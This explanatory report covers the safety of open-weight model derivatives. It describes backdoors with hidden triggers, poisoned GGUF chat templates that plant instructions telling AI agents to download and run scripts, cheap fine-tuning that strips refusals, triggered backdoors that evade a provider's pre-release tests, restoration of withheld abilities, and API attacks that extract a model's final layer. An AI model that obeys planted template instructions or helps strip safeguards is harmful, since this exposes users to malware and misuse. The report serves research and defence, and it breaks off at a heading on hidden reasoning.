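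Laufer and colleagues used such links to draw family trees. One starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Five fine-tuned models and 13 quantised ones descend directly from IBM's base. Only two of these 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own. Across Hugging Face, quantised copies are much less likely than fine-tuned ones to be used as the base for another model.

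*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads went to models at least two derivations removed from the original. A user of such a model depends on the work of several developers and may never have heard of the first one.

The models most often used as bases for new ones have changed quickly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models and the derivatives made from them. Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. The report counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and excluded copies that were merely repackaged to run on users' own computers.

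Qwen comes in many sizes, including small models that take little computing power to modify. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights accounted for about three quarters of the downloads in the study. The models most often built on are not necessarily the most used. On OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to hosted models, DeepSeek and Xiaomi had the largest shares of open-model use in January 2026. Download counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people.

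Some Chinese models have licences that set terms for companies that build large businesses on them. According to Lambert, the licence for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Products with more than 100 million users or $20 million in monthly revenue must also display the Kimi K3 name. Lambert adds that such branding requirements have largely not worked, so customers may not learn which model a product is built on.

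### Lost licences and documentation

Information about a model often disappears as people modify it. Laufer and colleagues found that the derivative listed a different licence from its parent in 15% of the pairs they examined. The changes tended to remove restrictions. Google's Gemma licence, for example, required anyone who shared a derivative to pass on the agreement and restricted some uses, including sexually explicit content. When a derivative's licence changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such restrictions.

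Changing a derivative's licence label does not necessarily remove the obligations attached to the base model. A business might choose a derivative because its page lists a permissive licence, without realising that the base model came with restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that makers feel more pressure to appear open than to comply with the earlier terms. The labels did change, but it is unclear from the data whether each maker changed them deliberately.

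Even permissive licences have conditions, such as including the licence text and keeping the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Where a model did have the necessary documents, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept its notice. The study covered models used in published software, so neglect by hobbyists cannot explain the whole problem.

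Derivatives also tend to have shorter model cards, the documents that explain how a model was made, what it is for and where it fails. In the family trees, a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its derivative's. About 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that marked the text as automatically generated. A short card can still be useful, but a card that software fills in from a template cannot include faults that the maker has not tested for.

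Earlier evidence suggests that many model cards do not even identify the parent model. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) analysed more than 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no card or one with no useful information about their origins. From a manual check of 500 cards, it estimated that fewer than half of the remaining models named their actual parent. Many named only the original base model and left out the models in between. Anyone trying to find every model affected by a fault therefore has to trace ancestry by other means.

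### What derivatives inherit

A derivative model starts with what its base has learned, including the mistakes. This is clearest in LoRA, where the new weights are W' = W + BA, the base weights W plus a trained update BA. Fine-tuning can correct a false belief or reduce a bias, but usually only if the maker knows about the problem and trains against it. It can also remove useful behaviour, including refusals. Alpaca once gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma had replaced it in 1974. Taori and colleagues expected Alpaca to have other faults from both LLaMA and the generated training examples.

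A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Someone could train one into a model, publish the model as a helpful derivative and wait for others to build on it. Ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor because they would not contain the trigger. Later training might weaken it, but the next developer has no reason to assume that it has. Casper and colleagues warn that long supply chains give a single participant more opportunities to introduce such behaviour and make it harder to decide who is responsible for the harm.

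Correcting a base model does not correct its existing derivatives. Suppose a developer discovers a fault in its base model W and publishes a corrected version, W + C. An existing derivative is still W + Δ, where Δ is the change from fine-tuning, so it does not include the correction C.

The maker of the derivative could add the fine-tuning changes, Δ, to the corrected base weights, W + C. But training fitted Δ to the old base, so the maker would have to check that the correction still worked and that the model had kept the skills it gained from fine-tuning. Repeating the fine-tuning on the corrected base may be safer, but it requires the original examples and more computing time. People who had built on the derivative would then have to update their own models. If IBM corrected Granite 3.1, none of its 146 derivatives would change until someone rebuilt them.

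### Poisoned files

A model file can also carry harmful material outside the weights. Many people who run models on their own computers download them in GGUF, a file format that llama.cpp reads. Besides weights, a GGUF file contains a chat template, a short program that arranges a conversation into the text the model receives. An attacker can alter the template so that it adds instructions the user never sees.

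*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the following day. Despite the title, the number of victims is unknown, because Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person or automated program can download a file several times.

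One account had published two models whose files contained a Windows trojan after the weights. The trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, did nothing at first because software that runs GGUF models does not read that part of the file. On November 26 the attacker changed the templates so that the models' responses would include a request to run a command that started the trojan. The other account's three models targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted a false instruction for the agent to download and run a script.

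Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, so the five malicious models found by the scan amount to about one in every 45,000 repositories of that type. This rate does not cover all kinds of malware. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) had reported in May that Hugging Face contained hundreds of malicious models that could run code on users' machines.

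These attacks also spread differently from a backdoor in the weights, because the malicious material is elsewhere in the model file and the weights themselves can be sound. Anyone who reposts a poisoned file passes on everything in it. Someone who extracts the weights, fine-tunes them and writes a new file would normally leave the trojan behind but might copy the altered template. Düzgün published a tool that rebuilds the file without the hidden material and leaves the weights unchanged.

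The attacker's update did not change copies that had already been downloaded. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), copies from before November 26 contained the trojan but not the template instructing users to start it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that all five original repositories were disabled by November 29, but that Ollama, another service for distributing models, still offered an identical copy of one file. The copy's page showed 173 downloads.

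## What happens to safeguards in modified models

A derivative model can lose the original model's safeguards even when its file contains no malware. Some developers remove trained refusal on purpose, and others weaken it by accident while training the model for something harmless. Either way, the model may answer requests that the original would refuse. Fine-tuning can also give a model a harmful skill that the original lacked, which improves its answers to requests that depend on that skill.

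### Why refusal is easier to remove than knowledge

During post-training, developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, using far less data than in pretraining, where the model gains most of its knowledge. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the company did this for the model's chat version. Meta collected prompts that tended to draw out harmful answers, paired them with safe responses and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. It then trained a separate model to score responses for safety and used the scores in reinforcement learning. Finally, it instructed the model to be safe and responsible, kept the safer answers that resulted, and fine-tuned the model to answer that way without the instruction.

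Each fine-tuning example pairs a request *x* with a response *y*. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this error:

error = −log p(*y* | *x*)

Here p(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model assigns to the response, given the request. If the response is a refusal and the model initially gives it a probability of 0.01, the error is about 4.6, using natural logarithms. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the error falls to about 0.1 and the model will usually refuse. The formula does not require the model to forget the answer it would otherwise have given. That information can stay in the weights, and later training can make the model likely to produce it again.

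Knowledge is much harder to remove from a model than refusal. Casper and colleagues report that developers struggle to remove or substantially change what a model has learned. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal can depend on a small part of a model's internals.

Removing a model's refusals does not add facts it never learned. A model that is weak in chemistry will still answer chemistry questions poorly, although it will refuse fewer of them.

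### Deliberate removal

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) measured how often Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model refused harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. The researchers wrote 783 requests with GPT-4's help, in seven categories such as hacking. The original model refused 744 of them, or 95%. After LoRA fine-tuning on one graphics processor, at a total cost of less than $200, it refused five, or 0.6%. Software counted refusals by looking for stock phrases. For the modified model, a person also read the responses, and the researchers used the higher of the two counts.

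The researchers also compared fine-tuning with a simple jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around refusals. On a separate set of 520 requests, the original Llama 2 chat models still refused between 35% and 55% with the jailbreak, while the modified 70-billion-weight model refused only five without it. Fine-tuning therefore removed refusals much more thoroughly than the jailbreak did, and users of the modified model did not need specially worded prompts.

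The change did not visibly reduce the model's general ability. Its score went from 62% to 63% on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. These differences are too small to suggest that the model improved. Both tests use short multiple-choice questions, so they would not reveal a loss of skill at long tasks such as building software.

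In the same month, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* how little training material was needed to weaken a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API. They gave each model 330 requests across 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's rules prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the share that scored 5. This measure is stricter than counting every answer that isn't a refusal, because a vague or useless answer may score below 5.

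| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 chat (7 billion weights), before and after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

A model's starting rates differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset. None of the harmful training examples appeared in the test, so the models had generalised from a few examples to new requests. The ten-example run cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took only five weight updates on Llama 2. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training made relatively superficial changes to these models.

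*Badllama 3* (2024) reports that removing safety training took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that training on a few dozen examples could still remove safeguards within minutes.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that leading open-weight models have the same weakness. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June. The unmodified model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that people who run the model themselves can bypass its safeguards, no matter how well it resists jailbreaks. CAISI did not test a modified copy,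 and it treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic did test a version of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, without its safety restrictions, and that it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its results fit CAISI's warning. Vonk, an advocate of running models locally, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200 in the blog post *Open weights, no brakes* (2026). That is more than the sums in the earlier experiments, but many individuals could still afford it.

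### Accidental erosion during ordinary fine-tuning

The last two rows of the table show results from Qi and colleagues' training of the models on harmless data. Alpaca is the set of instructions and answers that Stanford researchers generated for their chatbot, and Dolly is another collection of everyday instructions. Neither was designed to weaken refusals, but after one pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to nearly a third of the test requests. Llama 2's rate rose from 0% to 18.8% after training on questions and answers about images.

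The researchers offer two possible explanations. A network can lose earlier behaviour as it learns new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training a model to be as helpful as possible may also work against its training to decline some requests. The assistant in the Alpaca and Dolly examples tries to do what the user asks, so a model trained on them may become more likely to comply in general.

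Both models' safeguards weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, so a developer who tests only a few violent or hateful requests could miss much of the damage. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more passes through the same data did not always do so.

Accidental weakening of safeguards is a particular concern because the developer may have no reason to check for it. Qi and colleagues give the example of a developer who turns a safety-trained model into a tutor for high school students. The developer might test whether the tutor explains algebra well and assume that it refuses harmful requests as reliably as the original model. If the developer publishes the tutor, anyone who builds on it starts with the weakened safeguards.

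Makers can limit the damage by including examples of refusal in the training data. In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, this lowered the rate of harmful answers in every case but never returned it to the original 5.5%. Adding 500 refusal examples to the Alpaca dataset reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, while adding 1,000 reduced it to 22.1%. When the model was trained on 100 openly harmful examples, adding 100 safety examples reduced the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%.

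These percentages apply to two models from 2023, and newer models may lose more or less. Casper and colleagues, reviewing research up to 2025, still list benign fine-tuning among the changes that can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe at release. A developer can check for this by running the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, which takes little compute compared with most training.

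### Fine-tuning that adds a harmful skill

Ten training examples may be enough to remove a model's refusals and give access to knowledge already in the model, but they cannot teach it a field of science. Adding a skill is harder because the training material has to contain something useful that the model lacks, and whoever prepares the material needs a way to judge whether the model has learned it.

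A more capable model can supply some of the expertise that a modified open-weight model lacks. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that fine-tuning open-weight models on a stronger model's seemingly harmless scientific answers could improve their performance on dangerous chemical tasks. The stronger model's safeguards were working, but they screened each answer separately, and each looked acceptable.

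Lost refusals and added skills require different tests. Testers can check whether a model has stopped refusing by sending it harmful requests, but a high rate of compliance does not show whether its answers are accurate or useful. To detect an added skill, they have to measure the quality of the answers and compare it with the quality of the original model's answers once its refusals have been removed. Otherwise they could mistake knowledge that the original model's refusals had hidden for knowledge added by fine-tuning.

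### How common modified models are

Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. That equals about 0.2% of the site's public repositories in November. Makers choose their own tags, so the count misses modified models that they didn't tag this way.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports a wider search, covering January 2024 to early March 2026. The search found 3,471 repositories with original modified models and 8,164 with compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies for each original. Some of the originals may be separate modifications of the same model. About 41% of all entries had 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on many home computers.

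After a tool that automated the work appeared in November 2025, the number of original modified models published rose from about 89 a month over the previous 22 months to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Of these accounts, 61% published only one such model.

The download totals in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) overstate the demand for models whose refusals someone has removed, because the study also classed models that had never had safeguards as uncensored. It examined 17,104 language models on Hugging Face and classed 11,598 as uncensored, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. The most popular, with more than 19 million, was an early base model from Mistral, which many people would have wanted as a starting point for their own fine-tuning.

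Lin and colleagues inferred most of their labels from each model's ancestry and training data, because installing and testing every model would have taken too long. They checked 84 of the models at random and found that all were uncensored by the study's definition. If the sample was representative, the share of wrong labels is probably below about 4%.

Models labeled "uncensored" do not comply with every request. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Makers often advertise higher compliance. Stokel-Walker reports that one maker says its modified version of GLM-5.3 refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, but that figure comes from the maker's own tests.

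### What people use them for

10a Labs also searched GitHub for software built on modified models and found 1,643 applications. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%. Another 92 applications offered sexual role-play or stories. The researchers classified 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious because their makers had designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. They called the other 75% ambiguous.

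The 25% figure is a rough estimate, because an AI model did the classification in one pass and the researchers did not measure its error rate. The search also covered only public code. Criminals have good reason to keep their tools private, and people who only chat with a model at home do not usually publish an application, so the true mix of uses could be quite different.

Security testing is the most obvious legitimate use of a model whose refusals have been removed. A company may hire someone to write an attack on its own software, and that person's request can look identical to a criminal's. Because many cyber tasks serve both attackers and defenders, CAISI had to give its 30 test requests a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. A model that refuses all cyber requests will frustrate defenders, and removing its refusals is one way round the problem.

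To measure what models can do, researchers also need models that do not refuse, because a refusal counts as a failure on a test of ability even if the model could have answered correctly. CAISI therefore turned off the system safeguards of several closed models before testing them, but left their trained refusals in place. Outsiders studying an open-weight model can go further and alter its weights.

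Other users object to refusal in principle. The developer of one removal tool calls safety training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". According to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), the developer also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. The available counts neither confirm nor rule out this claim, and the developer has an interest in defending the tool.

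Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models can help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but he distinguishes determined criminals, who could remove the safeguards themselves, from everyone else, who can now download a model with them already removed. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not justify the risks. Arditi told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" and would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly all their restrictions.

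Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed for hacking, but a model that has merely lost its refusals may not fall under them.

### Closed models with fine-tuning access

Keeping a model's weights private does not by itself protect its trained refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites experiments by Qi and colleagues to argue that restricting open weights misses the underlying problem, because any model that customers can fine-tune has the same weakness. The results support that argument. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers more than Llama 2's, even though OpenAI controlled the training process and never released the weights.

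Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, reply that a provider can detect such an attack and revoke access to the modified model. They also say the attack is far cheaper when the weights are public. The 2023 experiment does not support the claim about cost, because the attack through OpenAI's API cost less than 20 cents. Their argument depends on how well the provider can detect an attack and what it can do afterwards.

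Qi and colleagues tested detection by running their 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. The screening in OpenAI's fine-tuning service blocked none of them. GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave all 100 the highest score for harm, so a better screen was already possible. But neither GPT-4 nor the moderation tools flagged another set of ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful. Training on those ten raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0% to as much as 87.3%. Screening is even less useful against accidental erosion, where the customer's data is harmless.

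A provider can also test the finished model before the customer can use it. This would catch much of the accidental damage to safeguards, but a determined customer can hide the damage with a backdoor. In one experiment, the altered GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 4.2% of test requests, close to the original's 1.8%, but to 63.3% of the same requests when they included a secret trigger.

The researchers told OpenAI about their findings before publishing them, and the company may have strengthened its checks since. The experiments still show why a provider should not rely on inspecting the data or testing the model once. A provider keeps its usual controls over a hosted model, including filters, monitoring and account bans. It might act too late to prevent the first harmful answers, but it can stop later ones. This is an advantage over an open-weight release, though it comes from the provider's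 continuing control of the system rather than from a more resilient model.

Screening also has a drawback for honest customers, because the provider has to inspect their training data. People who fine-tune an open-weight model on their own machines avoid this inspection, but they have to check for themselves whether the model still refuses what it should.

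## Withholding part of a model, and what others can rebuild

Developers sometimes withhold part of a model they release, such as one of its sizes or abilities. The fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can also restore what the developer withheld. How difficult this is depends mainly on whether the released weights still contain the underlying ability.

### A withheld size: Llama 2 34B

When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it published models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. It also trained a 34-billion-weight version and reported its test scores, but withheld the weights. A footnote in *Llama 2* says Meta was delaying the release because of "a lack of time to sufficiently red team". Red teaming means testing a model by attacking it as a hostile user would.

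The withheld 34-billion-weight model was less capable than the largest Llama 2 model, which anyone could already download. It scored 62.6% on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, compared with 54.8% for the 13-billion-weight model and 68.9% for the largest. Its absence mattered more to people with limited hardware than to those who wanted the strongest model. At 16 bits per weight, it takes up 68 GB and fits on one 80 GB processor, while the largest model needs 140 GB.

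The following month, Meta released a version of the 34-billion-weight model it had withheld, under the same licence as Llama 2. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta had trained this version on another 500 billion tokens, about 85% of them from computer code.

Outsiders could not recover the original weights from Code Llama, because its weights are the original weights plus the changes from further training, and Meta published neither part separately. But few users would have needed the exact original. Meta also released an instruction-following version of Code Llama, trained on the examples and human ratings collected for Llama 2's chat models, including the safety data. People could get a 34-billion-parameter assistant with much of the same safety training, although it specialised in programming. They could also download the version without the safety training.

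Meta is not known to have released the general-purpose 34-billion-parameter model, but Meta itself made much of the model's capability available to the public.

### A withheld ability: Chameleon's images

On June 18, 2024, Meta released two versions of Chameleon, with 7 and 34 billion weights. Chameleon can take in and produce any mixture of text and images, but the released versions produced only text. Meta had safety-trained them and licensed them for research only (Meta, 2024). The company acknowledged that "risks remain", without specifying them, and said it was not releasing the image generation model "at this time".

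Chameleon represents a picture as a sequence of 1,024 tokens. An encoder converts parts of the picture into lists of numbers and replaces each list with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. The number of that entry becomes a token. The model learns to predict image tokens in the same way it learns to predict words, and a decoder turns the predicted tokens back into a picture. Because Meta trained Chameleon on text and images together from the start, the released weights already held a great deal of information about how pictures look and how they relate to words.

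Chern, Su and colleagues restored the missing image output the next month (*ANOLE*, 2024). A language model's last layer scores every possible token. The researchers trained only the part of that layer that scores image tokens, which holds fewer than 40 million of the model's 7 billion weights, or less than 0.6%. They used 5,859 images, and training took about 30 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 chips.

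The new model, Anole, could draw pictures from descriptions and write illustrated text, such as an egg recipe with a photograph-like image at each step. Chern and colleagues judged it by looking at examples. They reported no image-quality scores and did not compare Anole with the version Meta had kept, so their work shows that image generation was restored but not how closely it matched the original.

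Chern and colleagues noted in their paper that the restored image generation had no safety training, and they asked users to interact with the model cautiously. Meta had trained the released versions to produce safe text, which gives little reason to expect safe images. In *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025), several of the same researchers later used Anole as the base for a model that creates images as intermediate steps while working through a problem.

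### A withheld base model: gpt-oss

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss assistants in August 2025 without the base models it had made them from. Some researchers prefer base models because their output is more varied and they show more directly what a model learned from its training data.

Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published a version of the smaller gpt-oss model that behaved much like a base model. He suspected that post-training had left most of the model's earlier knowledge in place, and that a small correction might restore its earlier behaviour. According to VentureBeat (2025), he trained a LoRA correction on ordinary web text. The correction contained about 60 million numbers, equal to 0.3% of the model's 21 billion weights. Training took four days on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

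The modified model continued ordinary text instead of reasoning about a request, and it gave some answers that OpenAI's version would refuse. In short tests it also reproduced passages from three of the six copyrighted books that Morris tried. OpenAI's post-training had made this memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it.

Morris said he had recovered the base model's "distribution" with some error, meaning that his model's next-token probabilities were roughly similar to the base model's. He did not claim to have found the original weights, since many different sets of weights can produce similar probabilities. Only OpenAI has the original base model to compare it with. Some post-training survived. When Morris formatted a prompt as a conversation with an assistant, the model sometimes still behaved like a polite chatbot.

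| Release | What the developer withheld | Substitute | Training for the substitute | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 2023 | The 34-billion-weight model | Code Llama 34B, from Meta | 500 billion tokens, plus later stages | The original general-purpose weights |
| Chameleon, 2024 | Image generation | Anole, from outside researchers | About 4 processor-hours | Meta's image-generating version |
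| gpt-oss-20b, 2025 | The base model | A base-like version, from Morris | 768 processor-hours | The exact base weights |

### Restoring a behaviour and adding an ability

Anole and Morris's model were cheap to build because Meta and OpenAI had already paid for the most difficult training. The released weights of Meta's Chameleon could already represent pictures, and those of OpenAI's gpt-oss could already continue ordinary text, so outsiders only had to change how the models used these abilities.

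Code Llama shows roughly how much computing it takes to add or greatly improve an ability. The original Llama 2 34B solved 22.6% of the short programming tasks in a test called HumanEval at the first attempt. After training on the extra 500 billion tokens, it solved 48.8%. *Llama 2* reports that training the 34-billion-weight model on its first 2 trillion tokens took about 1.04 million processor-hours. At the same rate, another 500 billion tokens would take about 260,000 processor-hours, or 65,000 times as many as Anole needed.

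This comparison is rough, because Llama 2 34B is about five times the size of the model behind Anole and could already write some code. But the gap is far too large for model size to explain. Restoring behaviour that a developer withheld from a model with the underlying ability takes far less training than adding an ability the model was never trained to have.

A developer that wants to keep a dangerous ability out of a release therefore has to act before or during the main training, for instance by filtering the training data. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in some experiments, but that one study found it ineffective in gpt-oss.

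Adding an ability also takes less computing power over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a training run that takes 260,000 processor-hours today would need only about 32,000 after two years. Leaving an ability out of the weights still gives a developer a lead, but others will eventually be able to train it in.

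Better training methods cause this fall in cost, and developers often keep their methods secret even when they publish the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider methods harder to protect than weights. A company can keep a weights file on a few secure servers, but its methods are also in researchers' notes, conversations and memories. Publishing the weights can also reveal some of the methods. At a minimum, anyone with the file can see how many layers the model has and how wide they are. If the model is hosted, outsiders have to work this out from its answers.

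### What output scores reveal about a hosted model

A company that hosts a model releases only its outputs, but those outputs can contain information about the weights. The reason lies in the last step of the calculation. Before it chooses a token, the model has reduced the whole prompt to a list of numbers, *h*. It multiplies this list by a matrix, *W*, to produce a score for each token in its vocabulary:

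scores = *Wh*

The length of *h* is the model's hidden width. *W* has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in *h*. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. The original LLaMA models, for example, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

Consider a toy model with four tokens and a width of two. Its final layer is:

| Token | First column of *W* | Second column of *W* |
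|---|---:|---:|
| cat | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 1 |
| fish | 1 | 1 |
| bird | 2 | −1 |

For each prompt, the score for "bird" is twice the first number in *h* minus the second. A customer sends three prompts and sees the four scores for each, but never sees *h*:

| Prompt | *h* (private) | cat | dog | fish | bird |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
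| C | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

The scores for C are the scores for B minus those for A. The scores for any further prompt will also be some combination of those for A and B, because the model builds all its scores from two private numbers. If the four scores could vary freely, the customer would need four responses to build all the others, but two are enough, which reveals that the model's width is two.

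The customer can learn part of *W* in the same way. The scores for A are the first column of *W* plus twice the second, and the scores for B are three times the first column plus the second. The customer therefore has two mixtures of the private columns but does not know the proportions. In matrix form, the customer can recover *WG*, where *G* is an unknown square matrix. A different *W* paired with a different *h* could produce the same scores, so the customer cannot tell from the scores alone which *W* the developer has.

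Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this to real models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They collected scores for thousands of random prompts and counted how many independent responses they needed to build the rest. Rounding errors blur the count, so they looked for the point where additional directions suddenly became very small. For five of six models with public weights, the result was within one of the true width. The exception was the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768 but produced an estimate of 757. The researchers found that it effectively used only 757 of its dimensions.

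Commercial APIs did not return a score for every token, but some returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower any token's score. By combining these two features over many requests, the researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores. OpenAI let them try this on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
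|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct, but asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. The researchers recovered the final layers of ada and babbage, up to the unknown mixing, and then deleted the data. They did not try to extract the layers for which the table gives estimates.

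In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and estimated, for less than $1,000, that GPT-3.5 Turbo had a width of about 4,096. Asking one group to keep the number private did little good because others could measure it.

According to the researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both restricted customers' ability to adjust token scores and see probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack considerably more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never let customers adjust token scores, so the attack did not work on its models.

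The final layer is a small part of a model. In the largest LLaMA, it would contain 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million out of 65 billion (0.4%). Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, which include steps other than simple multiplication. Knowing the final layer is not enough to run the model or remove its refusals. However, the model's width gives a clue to its total size, which OpenAI and Google had chosen to keep secret.

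### Distillation

A developer can use distillation to reproduce the abilities of a hosted model without its weights. The developer sends many prompts to the hosted model, called the teacher, and trains another model, called the student, on the answers. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca this way. The student has its own weights and may differ from the teacher in size and design.

Distillation is common and often permitted. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI released gpt-oss under a licence that lets others distil it into new reasoning models, as Interconnects' *gpt-oss* points out. The dispute in 2026 concerns companies that distil a hosted model against its provider's terms.

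A student model trained on a teacher model's answers does not automatically acquire the teacher's safeguards. It learns from the examples in its training set, and whoever collects them chooses the prompts. Suppose a company sends a teacher 100,000 programming questions. The answers will contain a lot of useful code and hardly any refusals, because few programming questions call for one. The company can delete any refusals before training. A student trained on the rest could become much better at programming without learning which requests the teacher would refuse.

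Distillation does not copy the teacher's system safeguards, which remain on the provider's servers. The student may also start from a base model that was trained on material the teacher's developer had filtered out. Casper and colleagues list distillation among the modifications that can impair a model's safety, and note that researchers have not yet tested it as an attack on safeguards designed to resist tampering.

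A developer can try to pass on the teacher's safeguards by including harmful requests and the teacher's refusals in the training set. The student can then learn to refuse similar requests. The developer can also give the student its own safety training afterwards. The safety of a distilled model therefore depends on decisions that the teacher's provider does not control.

Distillation makes an incomplete copy of a model. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between attacks that aim to match a model's performance on certain tasks and those that aim to reproduce its answer to every possible input. Distillation usually does the former. A student that matches its teacher on mathematics may do much worse at translation if its training set contained no translation examples.

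### Why developers hide reasoning

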